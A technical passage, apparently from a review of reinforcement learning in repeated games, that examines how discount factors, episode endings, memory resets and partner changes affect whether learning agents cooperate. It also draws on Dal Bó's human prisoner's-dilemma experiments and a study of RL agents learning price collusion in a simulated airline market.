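The parameter λ ranges from 0, where the estimate relies on the critic after a single reward, to 1, where it uses all the observed rewards. If the critic's value prediction already accounts for the punishment, it drops right after the betrayal, and the first term contains the whole loss. Otherwise, the error appears only when the punishment arrives, with weight (γλ)ᵏ instead of γᵏ. The table uses λ = 0.95, a common setting.

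| Delay in steps | Objective, γ = 0.99 | Unanticipated loss, γ = 0.99 | Objective, γ = 0.999 | Unanticipated loss, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective horizon ten times longer, but a punishment 100 steps away that the critic did not predict still has a weight of only half a percent in the advantage estimate. An experimenter who raises γ, leaves λ unchanged and sees no change in cooperation therefore cannot conclude that patience makes no difference. Many implementations also cut the sum off at the end of a fixed batch of steps and rely on the critic's estimate for everything after that.

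The length of the segments on which a recurrent network is trained affects what it learns to remember. Experimenters usually train such a network on segments of experience, and the error signal flows back no further than the start of each segment. If a betrayed agent meets the cheater again 50 steps later, but the segments are only 20 steps long, no error signal connects the agent's choice at the second meeting with what it observed at the first. The network can store the betrayal, but it isn't trained to do so. If it never learns to retaliate, it is in effect a partner without memory, and no γ makes cooperating with it worthwhile. A network sometimes retains information for longer than a training segment, because its internal state carries over from one segment to the next, but this is unreliable. Garrido-Merchán's advice to choose the recurrent architecture and the discount factor together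 should extend to the segment length, which ought to exceed the delay between an offence and the first chance to punish it.

### What a γ close to 1 costs

Setting γ to 0.9999 would meet every threshold in the first table. Practitioners rarely do this, partly because returns get noisier as γ rises. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full return has a standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999.

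How much this matters depends on how the partner punishes defection. The net loss from cheating a grim-trigger partner grows faster than the noise, from 196 at γ = 0.99 to 1,996 at γ = 0.999. The net loss from a single defection against tit-for-tat hardly grows, from 0.97 to 0.997, so detecting it takes about nine times as many sampled returns at the higher γ.

A higher γ also slows convergence in many algorithms, which *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) describes as well known. In exact dynamic programming, for example, each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing that error to 1% of its initial size takes up to 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

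### Discounting as regularisation

When data are scarce, a lower γ can also produce a better final policy, even if the experimenter evaluates that policy with a higher γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as protection against overfitting. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor γₑ, which is part of the task, from the guidance discount factor γ, which the planner uses. With the rewards fixed, they count how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state could be optimal. For γ close enough to 1, nearly every policy could be. A planner with little data and many candidate policies is likely to choose one that fits the noise in its sample.

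Their bound on the resulting loss has two terms:

loss ≤ (γₑ−γ)Rmax / [(1−γₑ)(1−γ)] + [2Rmax/(1−γ)²] √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here Rmax is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of samples for each state and action. The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls as n grows.

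Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, with γₑ = 0.99 and between 5 and 50 short trajectories of data. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data, so no fixed value was best at every sample size. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held out from planning, did almost as well as the best fixed value at each sample size. The researchers warn that a small held-out set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

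For learners that bootstrap, Amit and colleagues found an exact equivalence. Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods to which Q-learning belongs, produces the same sequence of estimates with a reduced γ as with the original γₑ plus a penalty of

[(γₑ−γ)/2γ] V(s)²

provided that the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.05. The penalty discourages large value estimates and so dampens errors in them.

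They also trained a deep actor–critic algorithm on simulated robots, with at most 200,000 steps of experience and 20 runs per setting, and scored the final policies on undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with fewer steps, although results varied widely between tasks. In separate experiments with small grid worlds, a lower γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. Two agents that have settled into cooperation produce very uneven data, because they almost never visit the states that follow a betrayal. The regularising benefit of a lower γ is therefore likely to be smallest where the learner most needs accurate estimates of punishment.

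*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset without further interaction. It finds that lowering the discount factor has the same regularising effect when the dataset is small or covers the task poorly, and a second effect that can help with large datasets if the algorithm has no other safeguard against overconfidence. The second effect arises because planning with (1−ε)γ is equivalent to planning with γ for the worst case when the environment can move the agent to any state with probability ε at each step. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to an ε of about 4%. In a repeated game, this is like assuming that any relationship has a 4% chance per step of collapsing into its worst state, whatever the agent does.

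How much reward an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on how strongly its actions influence the next state. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) includes this influence in its bounds, measured as the largest difference that a choice of action makes to the probabilities of the next state. If it is 0, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. Against a tit-for-tat partner it is 2, the maximum, because the learner's action fully determines the partner's next one. Lefebvre and Durand show that the measure stays the same or shrinks when the agent sees only part of the state, and they argue that short horizons may be especially useful there. In a social dilemma, the same result calls for caution, because an agent that cannot tell when its partner is retaliating will underestimate how much its own defection reduces its later rewards.

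All of this work concerns a single learner in a fixed environment, where lowering γ trades some foresight for better estimates. When a partner retaliates, lowering γ can also change the best action from cooperation to defection. The values that did best in Jiang and colleagues' random problems would all be too low for cooperation with tit-for-tat, even with a delay of one step. An experimenter who tunes γ for stable or data-efficient learning can therefore remove the incentive to cooperate without noticing. A search over γ should start from the converted threshold to avoid this.

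The discount factor γ need not be raised to 1 either. Lefebvre and Durand use the Blackwell discount factor, the value above which the optimal policy no longer changes. Against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this value is 2/3 per round. A higher γ widens the margin in favour of cooperation but does not change the best reply.

### Maximising average reward instead

If a task involves neither impatience nor random stopping, the agent can instead maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited future:

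ρ = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)] as T → ∞

When agents maximize long-run average reward, a permanent punishment counts equally whether it begins after 10 steps or 500. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation averages 3 per round, alternating between cooperation and defection averages 2.5, and permanent defection averages 1. Cooperation is therefore best, and there is no discount-factor threshold to compute. Against win-stay lose-shift, permanent defection also averages 3, so it ties with cooperation.

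Events that happen only a finite number of times do not affect the long-run average reward. A learner that defects once against a tit-for-tat partner and then always cooperates still averages 3. Average-reward algorithms also learn differential values, which sum each reward's difference from the average. Their bootstrapped target is r − ρ + v(s′), with no γ. With ρ = 3, the defection contributes 5 − 3 and the retaliation 0 − 3, for a total of −1, so the differential values include the loss. The learner still has to estimate that loss, and short returns, a low λ or short training segments can hide a late punishment, as they do under discounting.

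Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use average reward as the objective for agents that try to influence what their partners learn. An ordinary independent learner ignores this influence, whatever its discount factor. Kim and colleagues treat the partner's current policy as part of the state and its learning rule as part of the environment's dynamics. Their algorithm, FURTHER, infers both from the partner's actions and maximises the average reward after learning has settled.

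One test used Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two agents want to choose the same action but disagree about which. The partner was a Q-learner whose initial estimates favoured its own preferred action, S. If the agent keeps choosing B, it earns 0 until the partner's estimate for S falls below that for B, and 2 per round from then on. If agreeing on S gives the agent 1 per round, as in the usual version of the game, a discounting agent should be willing to wait m rounds when γᵐ ≥ 1/2, the same condition as for grim trigger.

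FURTHER consistently got its partner to choose B. LILI, which also models the partner's learning but maximises discounted return, often settled for S. A third method, which discounted return and ignored the partner's learning, did worse than both. Kim and colleagues varied LILI's discount factor and found that it fell short of FURTHER at every value, with large errors in its value estimates as γ approached 1. For any finite wait, some γ below 1 is high enough to make waiting worthwhile, so the failure near 1 looks like an estimation problem rather than a flaw in the objective.

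These results do not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, which was not among the games in the main experiments. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agent used its longer view to get the outcome it preferred, at the partner's expense. The theory also assumes that the agents can eventually reach any state from any other, so that the long-run average reward does not depend on where they start. A grim-trigger partner violates this assumption, because after one defection the learner can never again average a reward of more than 1.

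## Choosing how an episode ends

The thresholds so far assume that another round may always follow, but training episodes end. An agent's incentives near the end depend on whether it can predict when the episode will end and on how its learning rule values the rounds that would have followed. With the game fixed at ten rounds, one flag in the code can determine whether an agent learns to cooperate or defect in the last round.

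### A known last round

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds, and both know this. In round 10 their actions cannot affect any later payoff, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round 9 both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating cannot raise their later payoffs and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1.

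Game theorists call this argument backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that, by this argument, permanent defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of a game with a known, fixed length. The argument does not depend on the discount factor γ, so raising γ to make the players more patient does not change the result, and neither does extending the game to a thousand rounds.

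The backward induction argument requires strong assumptions about what the agents know. An upper bound on the game's length must be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If the bound is 15 rounds, both agents defect in round 15 if they reach it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. The argument therefore still holds when the length is drawn uniformly between 7 and 15 rounds, but not when there is a constant chance of continuing after each round, because then no round is certain to be the last.

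Rationality must be common knowledge as well. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if an agent thinks its partner might be playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. The agents must also keep believing each other rational after seeing evidence against it. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, which the theory rules out, each must still expect the other to defect in round 9. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma is not one of these games because the agents move simultaneously.

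Reinforcement learners do not reason this way, but training can take them to the same place. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, raise this concern about fixed-length episodes in a climate-negotiation simulator. Consider a learner that can see the round number and faces a grim-trigger partner that ignores it. With two rounds left, the learner gets T + γP if it defects now, or R + γT if it waits until the last round. Waiting is better when

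R + γT > T + γP, or γ > (T−R)/(T−P)

which is the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2 again. Above it, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If the partner learns to do the same, cooperating in round 9 no longer protects anything, and the best reply is to defect from round 9 onwards. Each further adjustment removes another round of cooperation.

This unravelling can be slow. Defecting one round earlier gains only 2 points, and only once the partner has learned to defect in all the later rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, an agent that defects only in the last one raises its total from 300 to 302, a gain that noise in learning may hide. Training can therefore end with cooperation only partly unravelled. People, too, mostly defect only in the final few rounds, and one kind of language-model agent in *Theory of Scene* (2026) preserved a shared resource until the known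 end approached.

Unravelling also requires a policy that can identify the last round. An agent can do this if its observation includes the round number or if its recurrent network counts rounds from the start of the episode. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous joint action, so it cannot reserve defection for the last round.

### The target in the last round

Even without a visible clock, the end of an episode affects learning through the target used for the last update. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, distinguish two ways for an episode to end. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure, and no reward can follow it. Truncation means that the experimenter stopped an episode that could have continued. For a learner that bootstraps after each step, the targets are

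terminated: r

truncated: r + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the episode stopped.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, both agents have cooperated so far, and γ = 0.9. The next state is then worth 30 if the learner cooperates and 10 if it defects.

| Action in the last round | Target with termination | Target with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 |
| Defect | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 |

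Defecting is better by 2 if the episode ends by termination, but cooperating is better by 16 if it ends by truncation, even though the agent will never play the rounds that account for the difference.

Bootstrapping can have this effect only if the learner has already defected in earlier rounds, kept playing, and learned from what followed that the state after a defection has a lower value.

The learner must also bootstrap from the final state of the episode. Many implementations run several copies of an environment and restart each one automatically when its episode ends. If the code uses the first state of the next episode as s′, the partner in s′ is about to cooperate, whatever the learner just did. The code then adds 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the reward for either action, so the target is 30 for cooperating and 32 for defecting, and neither target reflects the partner's punishment for defection.

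Zehnder (2026) notes in *rl-triton* that the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, so the program must supply the correct continuation value separately. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes a change that makes using the wrong value less likely. The library's vectorised environments now return the finished episode's last observation before they reset, whereas they used to put it in a separate dictionary of auxiliary information.

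### Where the distinction comes from

The case for treating the two endings differently in learning code goes back to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018). They argued that if a time limit is part of the task, the agent should observe the remaining time and the last target should be r alone. If the limit is only there for convenience in training, the agent should bootstrap when it reaches the limit, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

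One of their examples, the Last Moment problem, resembles cheating a grim-trigger partner just before the game ends. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and receives −1 in every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump in the last step, but an agent can do this only if it knows how many steps remain. Without that information, it does best by never jumping.

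Pardo and colleagues also trained three tabular Q-learners in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, episodes lasted at most three steps, and γ was 0.99. The learner that did not observe the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. The learner that observed the time went there only if it had enough time left, and otherwise stayed put. The learner that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the more rewarding goal from anywhere in the grid, although it never experienced more than three steps in a row.

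The same differences appeared in simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common actor–critic method. Across 19 control tasks, adding the remaining time to the observation significantly improved performance and stability. Without it, training often diverged at γ = 1. A one-legged robot that observed the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, since it would not have to deal with the fall. When Pardo and colleagues let agents run for up to a million steps, those that had bootstrapped at a limit of 300 steps did much better than standard agents.

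Treating time limits as terminations also interferes with experience replay, in which a learner reuses stored transitions. As an agent's behaviour changes, it reaches the limit more or less often and in different states, so older transitions no longer reflect where episodes end. In a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning performed much worse with a larger replay buffer, but bootstrapping at the limit almost removed this effect. None of these experiments involved a second learner.

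### How Gymnasium marks the end

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used interface between environments and learning algorithms. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, returned a single signal called `done` after each step, which showed whether to reset the environment. Gym recorded elsewhere whether a time limit had caused the reset, and many programmers ignored that information. The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* say that most deep reinforcement learning implementations are incorrect for this reason. Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 correctly handled the difference between time limits and other endings.

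The interface now returns `terminated` and `truncated` separately. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

`truncated` does not appear, because the learner should bootstrap after a truncation as it does mid-episode. The Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* shows that PettingZoo, a related library for multi-agent environments, also returns both signals.

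Gymnasium's `TimeLimit` wrapper, which stops an episode after a set number of steps, always reports a truncation, whichever ending the experimenter intends. Using it to end a prisoner's dilemma after ten rounds therefore sets up an unlimited game that happens to stop after ten. For a game of exactly ten rounds, the environment itself should return `terminated` after the tenth, and the observation should include the round number, which Gymnasium's `TimeAwareObservation` wrapper can add. If every episode has the same length, the number of rounds played is as informative as the number remaining.

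### When the agent cannot see the clock

Many experiments combine a fixed length and a termination signal with an observation that contains no clock. The agent then meets the end at what looks like a random moment. Suppose each episode has H rounds and a state is equally likely to occur in any of them. A one-step learner bootstraps in H−1 out of H updates and uses the reward alone in the remaining one. Its average target is

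(1−1/H)[r + γV(s′)] + (1/H)r = r + γ(1−1/H)V(s′)

The learner therefore behaves roughly as if its discount factor were γ(1−1/H). This agrees with Pardo and colleagues' account of their three-step grid, in which the learner bootstraps two thirds of the time from cells not next to a goal.

An episode must have at least γ/(γ−g) rounds to reach a per-round threshold g. At γ = 0.99, that rounds up to 3 rounds for grim trigger and 4 for tit-for-tat. In games where cheating and retaliation are many steps apart, the correction matters more when γ is close to 1. With episodes of 1,000 steps, it reduces the effective horizon from 100 steps to 91 at γ = 0.99, but from 1,000 to 500 at γ = 0.999.

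The approximation fails for learners that use the whole return of an episode, as REINFORCE does, because they never bootstrap. Pardo and colleagues note that such methods are not affected by value leaking from states the agent has no time to reach. A defection with m rounds left is followed by m rounds of punishment, so a defection in the last round goes unpunished. If the learner cannot observe the time remaining, it averages over these cases. The table compares the later loss from defecting against a grim-trigger partner under the two methods, at γ = 0.99 and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The one-step column assumes that episodes end equally often in every state. Cooperation is better when the loss exceeds the immediate gain of 2 from defecting.

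| Rounds per episode | γ(1−1/H) | Later loss, one-step learner | Later loss, full returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.660 | 3.9 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.743 | 5.8 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 98 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 180 | 178 |

In three-round episodes the two methods favour different actions, although the preference is slight with full returns. In short episodes the one-step learner estimates about twice the loss that full returns give. It treats the end as a constant risk of 1/H, which implies an average of H−1 more rounds from any round, whereas the true average from a randomly chosen round is (H−1)/2. In long episodes the discount factor γ limits the horizon well before the end does, so the two estimates are nearly the same. Multi-step returns and generalised advantage estimation fall between the two methods.

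The assumption that episodes end equally often in every state can also fail. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in its starting state throughout ends there once every H steps, while one that always leaves never ends there. Something similar happens with grim trigger. If the learner first defects in a random round and is punished until the end, the punished states occur late in the episode. About 2/H of the updates from those states are terminal, compared with 1/H for a pair that always cooperates.

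A terminal update counts everything after it as 0, so adding a constant to every payoff can change what the learner prefers, although it does not affect the thresholds derived earlier. Frequent endings make the punished state look worse when payoffs are positive, which favours cooperation, but make punishment look milder when payoffs are negative. It is worth checking the sign of the rewards before comparing experiments in which the learner cannot observe the time step.

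Agents may also work out the time even when the clock is hidden from them. A recurrent network can learn to count steps, and Pardo and colleagues list other clues, such as the distance a robot has travelled. Even a memory-one policy can identify the first round, because there is no previous action to observe, so in a two-round game it can also identify the last.

Confusion about what players know can affect how results are interpreted, as well as training. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that judged cooperation against the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known end. The language models played a fixed 15 rounds and saw the current round number, but they were not told when the game would end. The prediction therefore did not apply, and their sustained cooperation was not evidence that they had departed from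 it.

### Comparing the options

The table compares five ways to end an episode for a learner that estimates values accurately and faces a grim-trigger partner at γ = 0.9. The fixed-length episodes have ten rounds.

| Ending | Last target | Best reply the learner should find | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round per episode | r | Defect | Retaliation cannot arrive |
| Fixed end, visible clock | r | Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | Cooperation can unravel if the partner also adapts |
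| Fixed end, hidden clock | r | Cooperate throughout | The incentive depends on H and on how the learner estimates returns |
| Random end, continuation probability p | r | Cooperate if pγ is at least 1/2 | Episode lengths vary widely |
| Truncation with bootstrapping | r + γV(s′) | Cooperate throughout | The value of the final state must be accurate |

If episodes last only one round, a learner cannot gain from cooperating, whatever the value of γ. Marking the episodes as truncated does not help if every episode starts afresh. The learner would bootstrap from the states that follow a betrayal or a kept agreement, but it never acts in those states and so never learns their values. In a table, those values stay at their initial settings, and a neural network can only extrapolate them. The same problem arises when an episode is shorter than the time a partner needs to retaliate.

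A fixed end with a visible clock suits tasks that have a real deadline and studies of how cooperation breaks down near one. Hiding the clock is harder to justify because the strength of the incentive then depends on details of the algorithm.

To study a relationship with no definite end, an experimenter can either end episodes at random or truncate them. Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest drawing episode lengths from a distribution such as the geometric, which gives the same chance of stopping after every round. The agent then does not need a clock, because the number of rounds already played gives no information about how many remain. A random end is a real termination, so the last target is the reward r.

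To match an unlimited game with γ = 0.9, the experimenter can set p to 0.9 but must then raise γ to 1, because the two factors multiply. Random endings add noise, since episodes at p = 0.9 last 10 rounds on average with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Most programs also set a maximum length. If a randomly ending game reaches this limit, the program should report a truncation and bootstrap. Otherwise, the limit becomes a known last round for any agent that can count rounds.

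Truncation avoids the variation in length but relies on the learner's value estimates. A method that uses only observed rewards cannot bootstrap, so it must run past the rounds it learns from until discounting has made the rest negligible. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives the total weight left after L steps as at most γᴸ/(1−γ). *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to choose how much longer to run an episode. To keep the omitted return below a tolerance τ when no reward exceeds rmax, the number of extra steps must be at least

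ln[τ(1−γ)/rmax] / ln γ

With a largest payoff of 5 and a tolerance of 1, this is 38 extra rounds at γ = 0.9 and 619 at γ = 0.99. The tolerance should be small compared with the margin by which cooperating beats defecting. At γ = 0.99, cooperating throughout against tit-for-tat beats defecting once by just under 1, so a tolerance of 1 is too large.

### Memory and partners between episodes

An agent can retaliate in a later episode only if it remembers the defection and meets the defector again, so resetting its memory between episodes prevents retaliation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes a memory-one policy with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four joint actions that could precede a later move. After a reset, the agent uses the same opening probability whether its partner cooperated or defected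 at the end of the previous episode. Garrido-Merchán's single bit of memory can therefore support cooperation within an episode but not from one episode to the next.

A recurrent partner that carries its internal state into the next episode can retaliate there for an earlier defection. But if the learner's last target in the first episode is just the reward r, the learner attributes none of that punishment to the defection. Partial-episode bootstrapping does not connect the two episodes either, because it values the state in which the first one stopped and never treats the reset as a transition.

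To account for retaliation across episodes, the learner has to treat the sequence of episodes as one continuing game, with episode boundaries only dividing up the data. Its state must include what the partner remembers, and at the end of each episode it must bootstrap from the actual first state of the next. Bootstrapping this way is a mistake when memories are reset between episodes.

Changing partners weakens the incentive even in a continuing game. Suppose a new partner that knows nothing of the past replaces the current one with probability q after each round. A defection can be punished in the next round only if the same partner is still there, so punishment has a weight of γ(1−q) and cooperation requires

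γ(1−q) ≥ g

At γ = 0.99, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when partners are replaced in up to 49% of rounds, and tit-for-tat in up to 32%. If partners change only between episodes and the last step's target is treated as terminal, the learner's objective already excludes all later rewards, so changing partners removes no further incentive. It can still affect what the learner encounters, because a new partner may respond differently to the same betrayal.

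An agent that keeps its memory when its partner changes can punish the new partner for what an earlier one did. Under grim trigger, one defection would make it defect against every later partner. Clearing its memory at each change prevents this, as does including the partner's identity in the observation. But when a partner returns, only an agent that has kept its memory can respond to what that partner did before.

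## Experiments that change how long the game lasts

Lengthening a game can change two things. The agents play more rounds, and if the end is uncertain, they can always expect that another round may follow. In theory, only this expectation makes cooperation sustainable, so an experimenter who finds more cooperation in longer games still has to show which change caused it. Economists have separated the two effects in experiments with human players, and the same design works for learning agents.

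### Students playing for money

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for real payments. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game went on. The continuation probability p was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other half, each pair played exactly one, two or four rounds and knew the number from the start.

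Each student played up to ten games under each rule and never met the same partner twice. Dal Bó also arranged the pairings so that no student's choice could affect a later partner indirectly through other players. A partner could therefore punish a defection only within the same game, as with learners whose memory and partners change between episodes.

The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated in each round. It excludes the first three games under each rule, when many students were still learning. In one-round games, 9% to 10% cooperated.

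| Round | Random end, p = 1/2 | Exactly 2 rounds | Random end, p = 3/4 | Exactly 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 6.9 | 40.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 19.9 | – | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | – | 34.6 | 10.6 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because it is the only round in which both groups expect the same number of further rounds. Cooperation was 46.2% with a random end and 34.6% with a fixed one. By the fourth round, students in the random game could expect three more rounds on average, while those in the fixed game had none left and cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game.

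Without the fixed-length games, the results from the random-length games would have been misleading. First-round cooperation rose from about 10% in one-round games to 46.2% in random-length games with p = 3/4, but about two thirds of that increase also appeared in four-round games with a known end. In the shorter games, however, a second fixed round added only 3 percentage points, and making the end random added another 18.

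Between the students' first and tenth games, cooperation over all rounds fell from 27% to 7% in the fixed one-round games and from 32% to 21% in the four-round games, but rose from 40% to 46% in the games with p = 3/4. Cooperation that came from length alone therefore faded with practice. An experimenter who looked only at the first games would have missed this decline, and one who stops training learners early could make the same mistake.

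Dal Bó ran a separate experiment to check whether the students cooperated more under the random rule because they overestimated how long the games would last. In that experiment, 92.7% of participants estimated the length correctly or underestimated it.

### Payoffs and history

Dal Bó used two payoff tables, which give different critical discount factors. In the first, T, R, P and S were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so grim trigger needs a continuation probability of at least 35/65, or about 0.54. In the second, they were 100, 75, 45 and 10, so the threshold is 25/55, or about 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome only in the second game.

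The students' behaviour followed this difference. At p = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds in the first game and 18.8% in the second. At p = 3/4, which is above both thresholds, the figures were 20.7% and 25.6%. Cooperation was rare below the threshold, as predicted, but exceeding the threshold was far from enough to make it common. At p = 3/4, both players defected in nearly half of all rounds.

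The order of the games also affected cooperation. In the p = 1/2 games, students who had first played one-round games cooperated 15.3% of the time, while those who had first played the p = 3/4 games cooperated 38.0% of the time. Dal Bó suggests that players' earlier experience partly determines which of several possible equilibria they choose. The same could happen to reinforcement learners if an experimenter lengthens episodes gradually during training or starts from agents trained at another horizon. A fair comparison of horizons requires training fresh agents at each one or running the horizons in both orders.

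Earlier laboratory results had been less consistent. In a study by Murnighan and Roth, first-round cooperation rose from 18% to 37% and then fell to 29% as the continuation probability increased from 0.105 to 0.5 and then to 0.895. Dal Bó points out that these participants played against the experimenter rather than each other, and were not paid in proportion to the points they earned.

To copy the design with learners, an experimenter could train one group on episodes that end randomly and another on fixed episodes of the same average length, set γ = 1 for both, and show the second group the current round number. Matching the average lengths also gives both groups about the same amount of experience per episode. Unlike the students, who knew the rule before their first move, the learners would have to find out from their rewards how often the game continues.

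### Airline pricing with a known departure date

Deep reinforcement learners can also keep cooperating in games with a known end. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) studies this in a simulated market, where cooperation means that sellers collude to keep prices high and customers pay more.

Two identical airlines sell seats on the same route over 20 steps before departure. Each starts with 8,800 seats, enough to sell 440 per step. In every step, both choose a price from 15 options, and a demand formula divides 1,000 units of potential demand among the two airlines and not flying. Each seat sold costs the airline 1, so its reward is the price minus 1, multiplied by the number of seats sold. Each airline's agent observes the previous prices, the remaining seats and the time, and tries to maximize its total profit over the episode.

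Friedrich and colleagues needed two reference prices: the competitive price, at which neither airline can gain by changing its own pricing, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the airlines' joint profit. They computed both numerically because no formula gives them when stock is limited. For the competitive price, they treated the episode as a single decision in which each airline fixes all 20 prices in advance, and proved that a solution is also an equilibrium of the step-by-step game. The competitive price was 1.693 and the monopoly price was 1.925, both constant over the episode. Without a stock limit, the competitive price would be 1.471.

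If each airline could charge only 1.693 or 1.925, each step would be a prisoner's dilemma. The demand formula gives profits of roughly T = 410, R = 338, P = 305 and S = 216. Undercutting gains an airline 72, and each later step at competitive prices loses it 33, so a punishment has to last three steps to outweigh the gain. An airline also has enough spare seats to undercut, because selling at the monopoly price uses only about 7,300 of its 8,800 seats.

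Agents cannot punish each other after the last step, so if the competitive price is that step's only equilibrium, backward induction rules out collusion in every step. Friedrich and colleagues note that this condition holds in the standard market without stock limits, but that the usual uniqueness proofs fail once stock is limited. Their additional runs without a limit therefore test the theory more cleanly. DQN agents colluded more strongly in those runs than in the main experiment.

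### Measuring collusion over a whole episode

Friedrich and colleagues measured collusion by profits. In each step, they placed an agent's profit on a scale from 0 for the competitive profit to 1 for the monopoly profit, and averaged this over the episode:

Δᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ (Rᵢ,ₜ − Rᴺ) / (Rᴹ − Rᴺ)

Here T is the number of steps, Rᵢ,ₜ is agent i's profit in step t, and Rᴺ and Rᴹ are the competitive and monopoly profits. The researchers combined the two agents' scores into a collusion index by averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result, keeping the sign of any negative score.

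This gives a lower index when one agent profits at the other's expense. The score pairs 0.1 and 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and −0.1 and 0.3 all average 0.1, but their indices are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. The paper uses γ for the exponent that produces the square root, not for a discount factor. The lists of training settings for the two algorithms do not include a discount factor, so readers have to look in the published code to find the agents' effective horizon.

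### How the two algorithms colluded

The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and 100 with deep Q-networks (DQN). The agents in a pair learned independently and shared no weights.

| | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Collusion index, last 10% of training | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Index with the rival's stock hidden | 0.41 | 0.21 |
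| Index with the time hidden | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Prices within an episode | Start high, then fall gradually | Rise gradually, then fall near the end |

In this market, monopoly profit is only about 11% above competitive profit, so an index of 0.43 means roughly 5% more profit than under competition, and an index of 0.23 means between 2% and 3% more.

Both algorithms first learned to compete, because the agents explored heavily early in training and competitive pricing is the best reply to a rival that sets prices almost at random. As exploration declined and each rival became more predictable, prices rose together and levelled off above the competitive price.

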